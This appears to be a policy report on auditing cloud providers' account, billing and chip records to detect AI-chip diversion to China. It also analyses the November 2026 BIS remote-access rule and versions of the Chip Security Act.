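The table applies to an honest provider. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company has an unusually strong incentive to take part in false reporting when it and the AI developer belong to the same firm or are close partners. An auditor would need to check such a provider's logs against evidence from other sources, such as bank statements, electricity bills and a count of the machines.

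### From an account to a chip

Cloud customers usually rent "instances" rather than particular chips. An instance is a virtual machine that the provider's software creates on a physical server, called the host. An auditor would therefore have to join several records to identify the chips an account used.

1. *Account to instance.* The allocation log shows which customer had which instance, with start and end times.
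2. *Instance to host.* The provider's scheduling software records the host on which it placed the instance.
3. *Host to chip.* An inventory lists the chips in each host by identifier and position. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects these details.
4. *Chip to export file.* The chip's identifier, confirmed by attestation, leads to the record of its sale.

The dates have to match at every step. Suppose customer 4471 rented an instance from March 3 to March 10, and the software placed it on host 212. If a technician replaced one of the host's eight chips on March 6, the customer used nine chips that week. An inventory from June would list at most eight of those nine, and possibly none.

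Once the records are joined, an auditor can also work backwards from a chip. If one turns up in Shanghai, the auditor could use the allocation log to find the last customer whose instance ran on it and the date the rentals stopped.

Large AI customers often rent whole servers, which makes it easier to match account records to chip identifiers because there are fewer, longer rentals. But on some of these servers, called "bare metal", the customer controls all the software, so the provider can't rely on its monitoring agent to keep running. The provider still controls the network, and it could check the chips' identities before and after each rental.

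According to Heim and colleagues, none of the large cloud companies publishes its procedures for allocating machines and preparing bills, so outsiders don't know exactly how these processes work. An auditor would have to learn each company's system, and BIS would need a common format before it could combine the results.

### Reconciling purchases, chips and bills

The joined records allow a check that neither kind of data could support alone. Take an invented provider in Malaysia.

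| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold to the provider, according to Nvidia's records | 10,000 |
| Passed an identity check during the audit | 7,200 |
| Spares that the auditor counted in storage | 300 |
| Left to explain | 2,500 |

The provider billed customers for 5 million chip-hours over 30 days. One chip can account for at most 720 hours in that time, so the bills imply at least

5,000,000 / 720 ≈ 6,900 chips

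The division assumes that two customers never pay for the same chip at the same time. This is a reasonable starting point because Heim and Egan say that providers do not usually split AI chips between customers, but an auditor would have to confirm it.

These bills are equally consistent with 2,500 chips having gone to China and with the provider's innocence. The 7,200 chips that passed could have brought in all the revenue if customers rented them 96 percent of the time. If all 9,700 chips other than the spares are in the building, customers rented them 72 percent of the time, which is also believable.

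An auditor could learn more from higher bills. If customers were billed for 6.5 million chip-hours over 30 days, at least 9,000 chips must have been running, so the provider was renting out at least 1,800 chips that had not passed an identity check. This would be evidence in the provider's favor, since smugglers cannot easily rent out chips they have already sold. But the provider might have invented customers to account for missing chips, so the auditor would also need to see the payments.

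There could be several innocent reasons for the gap.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The chips are waiting for power or installation | Boxes that the auditor can open, and construction records |
| The chips are older models without suitable attestation | Serial numbers and a physical count |
| Outdated firmware or a firewall caused the check to fail | A successful check after the repair |
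| The provider uses the chips itself and bills nobody | Internal job logs and power readings |
| The chips are at another of its sites | An identity check at that site |
| The provider resold them lawfully | An invoice, shipping papers and confirmation from the buyer |
| The chips broke down | Warranty and repair records |

Breakdowns could explain only a small part of it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and its 300 spares would last more than six years, so the auditor might ask why it keeps so many. Failure rates elsewhere could be higher, especially in a new or badly cooled building, but they would have to be more than 50 times higher to explain 2,500 chips in a year.

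Electricity use provides another test. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 2,500 of them running at full power would add about 1.75 megawatts to the site's demand, before cooling. If the provider claims to be using the chips for its own research but the site shows no such increase, the claim is probably false. The test is less useful if the provider claims the chips are idle, because idle chips draw little power and boxed ones draw none.

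Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider using power meters for compute accounting, to check for hidden uses of declared data centers. They treat the search for undeclared data centers as a separate task that needs other tools, such as satellite images and inspections. Similarly, the reconciliation can show that 2,500 chips are missing from Malaysia, but not where they went. Baker and colleagues add that many of the technologies they describe do not yet exist or have not been rigorously tested.

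### The problem of rare offenders

An auditor could also look for suspicious accounts. If a customer says it runs a chatbot, for example, the provider can compare that claim with the pattern of use. Heim and Egan expect training a large model to produce heavy, similar traffic among thousands of chips and little traffic to the outside. A chatbot sends a steady flow of replies to many internet addresses, and demand usually dips at night.

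Software can learn to recognize such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, correctly identified the type of AI model in 95 percent of cases after training on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs. But the people who assembled this kind of data mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and with standardized software, and they weren't trying to fool the classifier. Heim and colleagues say that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for a provider that reports suspects to a regulator.

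Offenders are rare. A provider might have 10,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to customers breaking the rules, and a test might catch 90 percent of offenders while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Lawful customers | 9,980 | about 200 | about 9,780 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 218 | about 9,782 |

Only 18 of the 218 alerts, or about 8 percent, are correct. If the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of lawful customers, it would produce about 500 false alerts while catching the same 18 offenders. Even at 2 percent, two reports a year from this one provider would produce about 436 alerts, more than a quarter of the number of end-use checks that BIS now makes worldwide.

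Checking only accounts above a certain size raises the share of alerts that are correct. If only 500 of the accounts rent enough chips to matter, and 15 of the offenders are among them, the same test would produce 13 or 14 correct alerts and about ten false ones. But the threshold would exclude the other five offenders, who may have kept their accounts small on purpose.

The provider could instead apply a second test to the 218 flagged accounts, perhaps by comparing the payer with the registered owner. If this test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 16 offenders and four lawful customers would remain flagged. In practice, the errors would probably overlap. For example, an honest young company with foreign investors and a sudden need for chips might be flagged by both tests.

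All these error rates are invented. Neither Avellar and Grunewald nor Heim and colleagues report testing such an audit on a commercial provider's customer records or give an error rate for finding diverted use. Researchers can develop classifiers using data that Google and Alibaba have released from real computing clusters, but to measure how many offenders a test misses, they would also need to know which customers had broken the rules.

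A provider could get a preliminary estimate of its miss rate by letting researchers open accounts through shell companies and counting how many its staff caught. If the staff caught all 30 planted accounts, the miss rate for similar offenders would be below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Real smugglers might be more careful than the researchers, so the true rate could be higher.

### Resellers, shell companies and split accounts

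A provider's records identify only its direct customers, some of which may be resellers. Suppose a provider rents 2,000 chips for 30 days to a company in Singapore, which resells the time to 50 customers. The provider's report would list one customer and 1.44 million chip-hours. BIS would learn nothing about those 50 customers unless the reseller also had to report. If it did, BIS could compare the two reports. A reseller that accounted for only 1.1 million chip-hours would have to explain the remaining 340,000, equivalent to about 470 chips running all month.

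Shell companies are harder to detect because their paperwork may be complete. Heim and Egan recommend that providers ask large customers to name their beneficial owners and key personnel. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky client. Commissioning reports on 10,000 accounts would be costly, but it would be practical for the few that rent thousands of chips.

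The provider's own systems may offer better clues, such as two supposedly unrelated customers paying from the same bank account or logging in from the same network address. Large data transfers between their servers would suggest that the servers are working on one job. A customer can easily invent a new company name, but it would lose much of the benefit of a large cluster if it kept its machines from communicating.

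Heim and Egan propose warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of a compute threshold. A customer can avoid these warnings by dividing its work among several providers. For example, a customer that used 49 percent of the threshold at each of three providers would use 147 percent in total without triggering a warning. Banks call the equivalent practice "structuring", in which a client breaks a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit.

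Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to split the largest training runs among cloud providers. They assume a threshold slightly above the computing used for today's best models, and expect the next generation to need about ten times as much. A developer would then have to divide its work among more than ten providers, each with a great deal of spare capacity. The argument is much weaker for a lower threshold, such as an export rule might set, because two or three providers could then be enough.

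To catch split use, providers would have to share information. Avellar and Grunewald compare this with the arrangements that let US financial institutions warn one another of suspected fraud. Cloud companies have reason to hesitate, because a list of large customers is commercially valuable and competitors that exchange such lists may break antitrust law. Heim and Egan suggest two ways around this:

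- Providers report only to the government, which combines the figures and does not pass one company's data to another.
- Providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. They would learn only that a customer close to the threshold at one provider was also a heavy user at another.

Private matching works only if both providers have the same identifier for the customer. Matching company names would miss a smuggler who used a different shell company at each provider. Providers could also match beneficial owners or bank accounts, which would force the smuggler to find new people and open new accounts for each provider.

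### Audits that reveal less

These audits can expose information that lawful customers want to keep private. A sudden rise in a company's compute use could reveal to a competitor that it is training a new model, and foreign customers may not want the US government to have their names. US law also limits when a provider may give customer records to the government. The proposals include several ways to reduce how much customer data leaves the provider.

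| Design | What leaves the provider | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regional totals every six months | The amount of computing sold to each region, without names | Any individual offender, and shell companies registered elsewhere |
| Reports above a threshold | Names and totals for the largest customers | Small accounts and split use |
| Reports on suspicion | Records of customers whose use conflicts with what they declared | Whatever the provider overlooks or chooses to ignore |
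| Private matching | Names of heavy users that appear at more than one provider | Customers that use a different name at each |
| Review by an accredited auditor | The auditor's findings, with the full records kept from BIS | False records that the auditor accepts |

Regional totals would be the easiest to start with, because Heim and Egan expect providers to have the figures already. BIS could use the totals to decide where to investigate, though they would not identify a suspect. For example, if a country's customers bought five times as much computing as they had six months earlier, with no sign of a growing domestic AI industry, BIS could ask providers there for more detail.

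An accredited auditor could see the full logs and report only exceptions to BIS. This seems the best compromise for checking individual customers, since somebody outside the provider has to see names to recognize a shell company. But a provider could arrange for a "friendly" auditor, as one defendant allegedly did in the Super Micro case. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself, once it has an accreditation program.

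Confidential computing might eventually reduce the need for trust. The hardware would sign a statement about a job, such as how much computing it used, without exposing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

In 2023, Heim and Egan argued that the visibility of cloud use was a reason not to impose a general ban on Chinese customers. A provider can close an account at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it is sold. They wanted to block only companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted parties, from the largest amounts of computing, and warned that broader limits would drive customers to less regulated providers. BIS has since imposed a broader limit, and if they were right, the customers of most interest to BIS will leave the providers with the best records.

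### G42's assurance framework

At least one cloud operator has promised something close to continuous auditing. G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), said it plans to develop an "assurance framework" for the American chips it uses, and presented the framework as a model for other members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the AI supply chain. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee in February 2026 and called it a pilot.

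G42 described three parts:

- A "Common Operating Picture" would give continuous information on where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized.
- A "Regulated Technology Environment", a secured part of its data centers, would screen staff, restrict access and keep logs.
- Cryptographic tools would track how the chips are used, including what G42 calls "token-level tracking".

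The plan is unusual because it would track both chip location and customer use in one system. G42 has not explained what it means by "token", which in AI usually refers to a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. If G42 means this, an auditor would need to know which model was running, as well as the number of tokens, to calculate FLOP, because a large model does more computing per token than a small one.

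It is also hard to tell how much of the framework exists. G42 said in another press release that the Regulated Technology Environment had been approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The UAE Embassy in Washington says in an article that the Common Operating Picture "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" of the chips, and that advanced American chips arrived in the UAE in May 2026. Both organizations have an interest in further chip sales. Neither the announcement nor the embassy's article says how many chips the system covers, how often its checks fail or whether an outsider has tried to deceive it.

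G42 has more reason to cooperate than most cloud companies do. A Commerce Department rule of July 2026 let it receive the most advanced AI chips without a license, but that status expires in April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or obtains a new approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). The Commerce Department could use the deadline to ask for the missing figures. For instance, it could have an auditor choose 500 chips at random from the export records and give G42 a day to produce an identity check and a customer history for each.

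## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and imposed the limit on remote use for which Avellar and Grunewald designed their compute audit. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies from the day of publication while the agency collects comments, here until mid-January 2027. Under the rule, a company that supplies AI chips to a foreign data center, or runs one, may need a license because of who rents the chips. Whether a cloud provider's hardware is lawful can therefore depend on its customers.

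Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI under a recent executive order.) The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), treats that credit as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

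### Which customers trigger a license

The main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips or servers if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips concerned. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

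The headquarters test is less clear when a company's owner is a person. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies owned or controlled by individuals in the embargoed countries in the restricted group. Other law firms mention only the headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent. On their narrower reading, a Singapore company whose sole shareholder is a businessman in Shanghai might not be restricted, since he is not a parent company and has no headquarters.

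The rule also covers indirect use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three cases from the preamble: the data center's customer trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in training one, or provides a model to such a company. If a provider knew the purpose of a job, it could count the computing in the first two cases from its allocation logs. The third case is harder to measure. If a developer in Singapore rents 5,000 chips to run a chatbot and one of its thousands of business customers is Chinese, the cloud provider cannot tell from its own records how much computing served that customer.

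National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the new section does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering the requirement. According to WilmerHale, data centers that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

### The threshold in chips

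A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is then

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review article uses a slightly more exact figure for the H100 and gets the same answer. It also converts the threshold for newer products.

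| Product | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This is a small installation by industry standards. At the Earthmade price of $35,000 per chip, 758 H100s would cost about $26.5 million, and at full power the chips themselves would draw about half a megawatt. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. As each generation of chips gets faster, fewer will be needed to reach the rule's threshold, unless BIS raises it.

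TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to limit how much computing power restricted companies can use at once, not how much they use over time. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold, but it would exceed it by renting 760 for a weekend. At 40 percent utilization, the 750 chips would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the year, roughly nine times the total for the 1,000 chips rented for a month in the earlier audit example.

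The threshold applies to one data center or to "linked" data centers, meaning sites connected physically or digitally so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a job between two of its own connected buildings. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of two competing providers whose sites weren't connected, neither provider would seem to need a license. The company would have 1,400 chips, although it would struggle to train one model on all of them without linking the sites.

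Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether a provider must add up the computing it supplies to separate restricted customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold, but each company has less than a seventh of the threshold amount. Whether the provider's allocation log is evidence of a violation therefore depends on how BIS answers the question.

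### What a supplier must ask

Chip suppliers have to examine the data center's customers as well as the data center itself. Under a note to the new section, a supplier should obtain enough information about the data center's KYC checks to show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS says it included ownership so that companies could not get around the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

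If a data center refuses to answer a supplier's questions or is unable to, BIS treats that as a red flag. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. This is stricter than the older duty to ask questions, because a supplier that asked, got no useful answer and shipped anyway would now have to rebut that presumption.

It is less certain how detailed the data center's answer has to be. According to the National Law Review article, the supplier must collect the results of the data center's screening and be able to hand them to BIS. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer instead describes the requirement as information about the data center's screening practices and procedures. A provider could meet that description with a well-written policy document, which a smuggler's shell company could also produce. If the answer included the names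 of large customers and their parent companies and owners, BIS could check them against company registers. The rule's value for detection depends a good deal on whether suppliers ask for these names or only for policies.

Neither version produces the full cloud account record described at the start. Neither Jones Day's summary of the records BIS expects nor a separate one in the National Law Review (2026) includes usage logs, chip serial numbers or attestation. The checks mainly concern identity and ownership. Allocation logs and bills are more reliable, but they may stay with the provider unless BIS or a supplier asks for them.

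### When the customers change after delivery

A data center that complies with the rule when its chips arrive can break it later, so BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license even if the chips don't move. Whoever holds the chips must obtain the license, including an operator that had no part in importing them. When a sale needs no license, the supplier must warn the buyer about this requirement at the time of sale.

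For example, suppose a data center operator in Japan lawfully installs 5,000 H100s for European customers. In June it rents 600 to a Chinese games company. These total 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold, so the operator needs no license. In September the company asks for another 200. The total would rise to 12.7 million TPP, so the operator would need a license before agreeing.

Identity and location checks would not reveal the change. Utilization might rise, but a European customer could cause that too. The provider's allocation log would show that the threshold had been crossed, once somebody matched the account to a Chinese parent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Providers that do so will create the evidence an auditor needs, but for now they will be checking their own compliance.

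A data center that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies has 90 days to obtain a license if it wants to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as February 17, 2027, and stress that the provider must have the license by then, not just a pending application. The rule does not separately define "significant volume", though WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

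### The exclusion for recommender systems

No license is needed if the restricted company uses the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network shows next. BIS considers these systems a smaller security threat. The system must exist, and be used, only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, which links to the reporting instructions on its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* and warns that they may change.

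The exclusion could be hard to enforce. A video company might use 2,000 chips to recommend clips during the day and use the same chips to train a language model at night. The training would make the company lose the exclusion, but its bill would look the same because the provider charges for chips and hours. To tell the two uses apart, the provider would need a classifier of a kind that researchers have tested mainly on jobs they ran themselves. BIS will therefore often rely on the customer's own description of its work.

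### What BIS will receive

The rule does bring BIS some new data. Suppliers that ship without a license to US-headquartered companies in the five diversion-risk countries must file monthly reports under section 743.10. The National Law Review summary lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any other end users
- the export classification, product name and stock-keeping unit (SKU)
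- the TPP, quantity and transaction date

An SKU identifies a type of product, so identical B200 servers share one. Nothing else in the list identifies an individual chip. If a report to BIS listed 4,000 B200s that an American company received in Johor in January, an inspector could count 4,000 chips there but could not tell from the report whether they were the same ones or whether the operator had borrowed some from another site for the visit.

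Adding serial numbers to the reports would fix much of this. Nvidia already records them for warranty claims, and a supplier could attach a file of them to each report at little cost. BIS is still taking comments, so this change would be easy to propose, and it would give BIS a start on the chip register that CNAS and others have recommended. The register would cover only five countries and only American recipients, who are probably not the most likely smugglers. For other buyers in those countries, BIS could make the same list a condition of the license.

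BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that specified goods need a license because of an unacceptable risk of prohibited use. These letters may be the most practical part of the rule for detecting diversion. If a provider's bills and chip counts did not match, BIS could require a license for the provider's next delivery while it investigated, without first proving that chips had gone missing.

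### How BIS's position on cloud access changed

For years BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale quotes a BIS opinion that the service "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The user sends data and gets results back, while the chip stays in place. Cloud companies built their compliance programs around this advice.

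In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to shipments anywhere in the world that were "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company rented from another owner. At the time, CSET, a Georgetown think tank, advised BIS not to restrict American cloud companies from serving Chinese customers. It argued that the headquarters rule already addressed the greatest worry by stopping Chinese cloud companies from filling their own foreign data centers with controlled chips. It also argued that few Chinese customers were likely to need American clouds while the chips available in China were not far behind. Demand turned out to be higher than CSET expected. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have since become regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centers there have rented computing to Chinese companies.

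BIS tried a different approach in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The providers and their foreign resellers would each have run a customer identification program. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, they would have collected at least the following:

- the customer's name, nationality and address, with all beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, including card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets
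- an email address and telephone number
- the network addresses from which the customer used or managed the account

The law firm Miller & Chevalier adds that the proposal would have required providers to certify their programs to BIS every year and to report foreign customers' training of large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. BIS could also have ordered a provider to cut off a customer or restrict its access. The proposal would have made far more account data available to investigators than the November rule does. It would have applied to American providers' data centers inside the United States, but not to an independent foreign provider such as Megaspeed. BIS appears never to have made it final.

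A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. Buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. This was more than double the amount in the November rule. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

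BIS still addressed remote access in a policy statement from the same month, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS made supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a red flag is narrower than a general license requirement, and an article in the National Law Review concluded that no US export control would restrict cloud computing as a service once BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

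However, along with the new threshold, BIS now says that the 2023 control already required a license for chips destined for a data center if a restricted company was its "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The new threshold and this older test can give opposite results for the same data center, as two invented examples show.

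| Data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Older 50 percent test | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 400 | Exceeded (67 percent) | Not exceeded (6.3 million TPP) |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | Not exceeded (10 percent) | Exceeded (15.8 million TPP) |

An auditor therefore needs to know the data center's total capacity as well as each customer's share. BIS's view could also affect the Megaspeed inquiry. If investigators showed that a Chinese company had used most of the computing at one of Megaspeed's data centers, they might argue that supplying the chips was illegal from the start. A defendant would surely reply that BIS had told the industry for years that this kind of service was not an export, and had never clearly withdrawn that advice.

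### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS draws its powers over dual-use goods from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It calls the November rule "a logical extension" of its existing controls. If a company in Shanghai needs a license to buy 1,000 advanced chips, letting it rent the same chips in Malaysia without one defeats much of the purpose of the license requirement. That is a good reason to have such a rule, but it does not show that Congress gave BIS the power to make one.

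The wording of section 744.24 gives BIS a better legal argument. On paper, the section requires a license to export or transfer a chip, which BIS clearly may control, and treats the remote customers' identity as a fact about the chip's end use. The EAR already restrict exports for other end uses. The section would not limit how much computing a provider with no controlled chips could rent out.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the rule. It says BIS appears to be claiming authority over a service that foreign companies provide, contrary to BIS's earlier advice. It also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly let BIS control foreign persons' remote access to US-controlled technology. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export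 Controls Compliance Programs* likewise describes the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, prompted by what many saw as a gap.

An agency's support for a bill is weak evidence that it lacks a power, because agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have. The old opinion is stronger evidence. But even if WilmerHale are right, the problem affects some parts of the rule more than others. Nvidia's sale of servers to a foreign data center is an ordinary export, and BIS can ask what the buyer will do with them. If the chips have been in place for a year and the operator merely accepts another customer, BIS has to call that change a transfer. Its position is weakest for services that began before the rule, because nothing about the chips or their use has changed. WilmerHale also note that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day license would exempt the provider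 from.

The legally doubtful parts of the rule are the ones that depend most on cloud account records. If a court upheld only the controls on new sales, suppliers would still have KYC duties, but BIS would find it harder to act when an allocation log showed that a provider had taken on Chinese customers after the sale.

Congress could settle the question by passing the bill, which would give BIS clearer authority over remote access, though BIS would still need a way to find out who was using the chips. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule ten months later. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

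### How companies and governments responded

Nvidia's most visible responses were to halt shipments to four of the five countries and to require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool could help a provider account for its chips, but it does not collect customers' names, and how section 744.24 applies depends on who the customers are.

Cloud providers have a more awkward task because many of them promised their customers confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle a provider to the information it now needs, and suggests amending them to require customers to disclose their own customers. A large customer with a long contract has little reason to agree quickly. The firm also advises providers to plan for service interruptions and lost revenue. Honest providers in the five countries also carry a burden that competitors in countries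 such as Japan largely escape.

Governments have an incentive to help because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. BIS will also consider how well each of the five countries cooperates on enforcement when it reviews license applications. Malaysia's trade minister had already announced the disclosure plan for data centers in the week before BIS released the rule, according to The Vanguard USA. The plan covers GPU imports and power use, but BIS would also need customer records to enforce the new threshold.

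## The Chip Security Act

The November rule will give BIS monthly reports on some shipments, but the reports will not identify individual chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could fill that gap by requiring companies to show that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden country. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate companion, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill.

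The bill has changed considerably since its first version, which would have required location checks within six months. A later version would have the Commerce Department study the options first, and a company might be able to comply with it without any chip responding to a signal.

### Four versions

The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is a July 2025 draft that marks its proposed changes to the May text. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) summarized in its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Huizenga proposed adding another version to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

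| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text, as CBO summarizes it | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to verify | The chip's location | The chip's location, by a choice of methods | Not specified; methods could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Who is responsible | License holders report problems | License holders report problems | Exporters add the security mechanisms | Commerce decides by regulation |
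| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year | Not specified | Assessment in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule and mandate in one year |
| Reports to BIS | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has been tampered with | The same | Information on request | Optional: any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including tampering |

The July draft introduced the choice of methods, and the June amendment kept it with small changes. A company could use periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic certifications, or ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server. Commerce could also accept other methods that give "significant confidence". In the certifications, an American company or its subsidiary would confirm that it could account for all its chips and had kept them under secure control. The June amendment also allows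 certifications from other organizations that Commerce considers reliable. It calls them "attestations", although they are signed by a company rather than by a chip.

Only the ping-based method requires a response from the chip. Checking stickers against a list might satisfy the definition of an audit, although the dummy servers in the Super Micro case could have passed such a check. Commerce could justify demanding more, because the June amendment requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification". Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a certification from a large American cloud company in Japan but require pings from a new neocloud in Malaysia.

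The two reporting duties also differ. In the May and July texts, a license holder must report only if it obtains credible information that something is wrong. If 2,400 chips stopped responding, the exporter might argue that it had no such information. Under the June amendment, Commerce could require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place and a reasonable time for repairs has passed. A chip's failure to respond would then be enough to start an inquiry. But the amendment says only that the final rule "may" include this duty, so Commerce could leave it out. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters article carried by The Standard, describes notifying the government as a requirement, which fits the earlier texts better.

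The power to keep a register of chips may be the most useful one for detecting diversion. Both the July draft and the June amendment would let Commerce record every covered chip, with its location and current end user. The July draft would have let Commerce demand the information needed for the register only from license holders. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. The register would be close to the one CNAS proposed in 2023, but Commerce would not be required to create it.

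No version of the bill covers every chip that could be diverted. The June amendment applies to chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, so a chip already in Johor would not be covered until someone moved or resold it. The amendment also excludes chips inside the United States, so a smuggler like the one alleged in the Earthmade case could buy servers in California and, as the exporter, would be responsible for securing them before they left the country.

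### The bill's place in the defense package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes that defense policy bill every year.

News accounts from November disagree about whether the Senate's version of the defense bill already included the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that it did, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT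 Technology Review, described the three bills as still under consideration for the Senate's version. The House-passed version lacked comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

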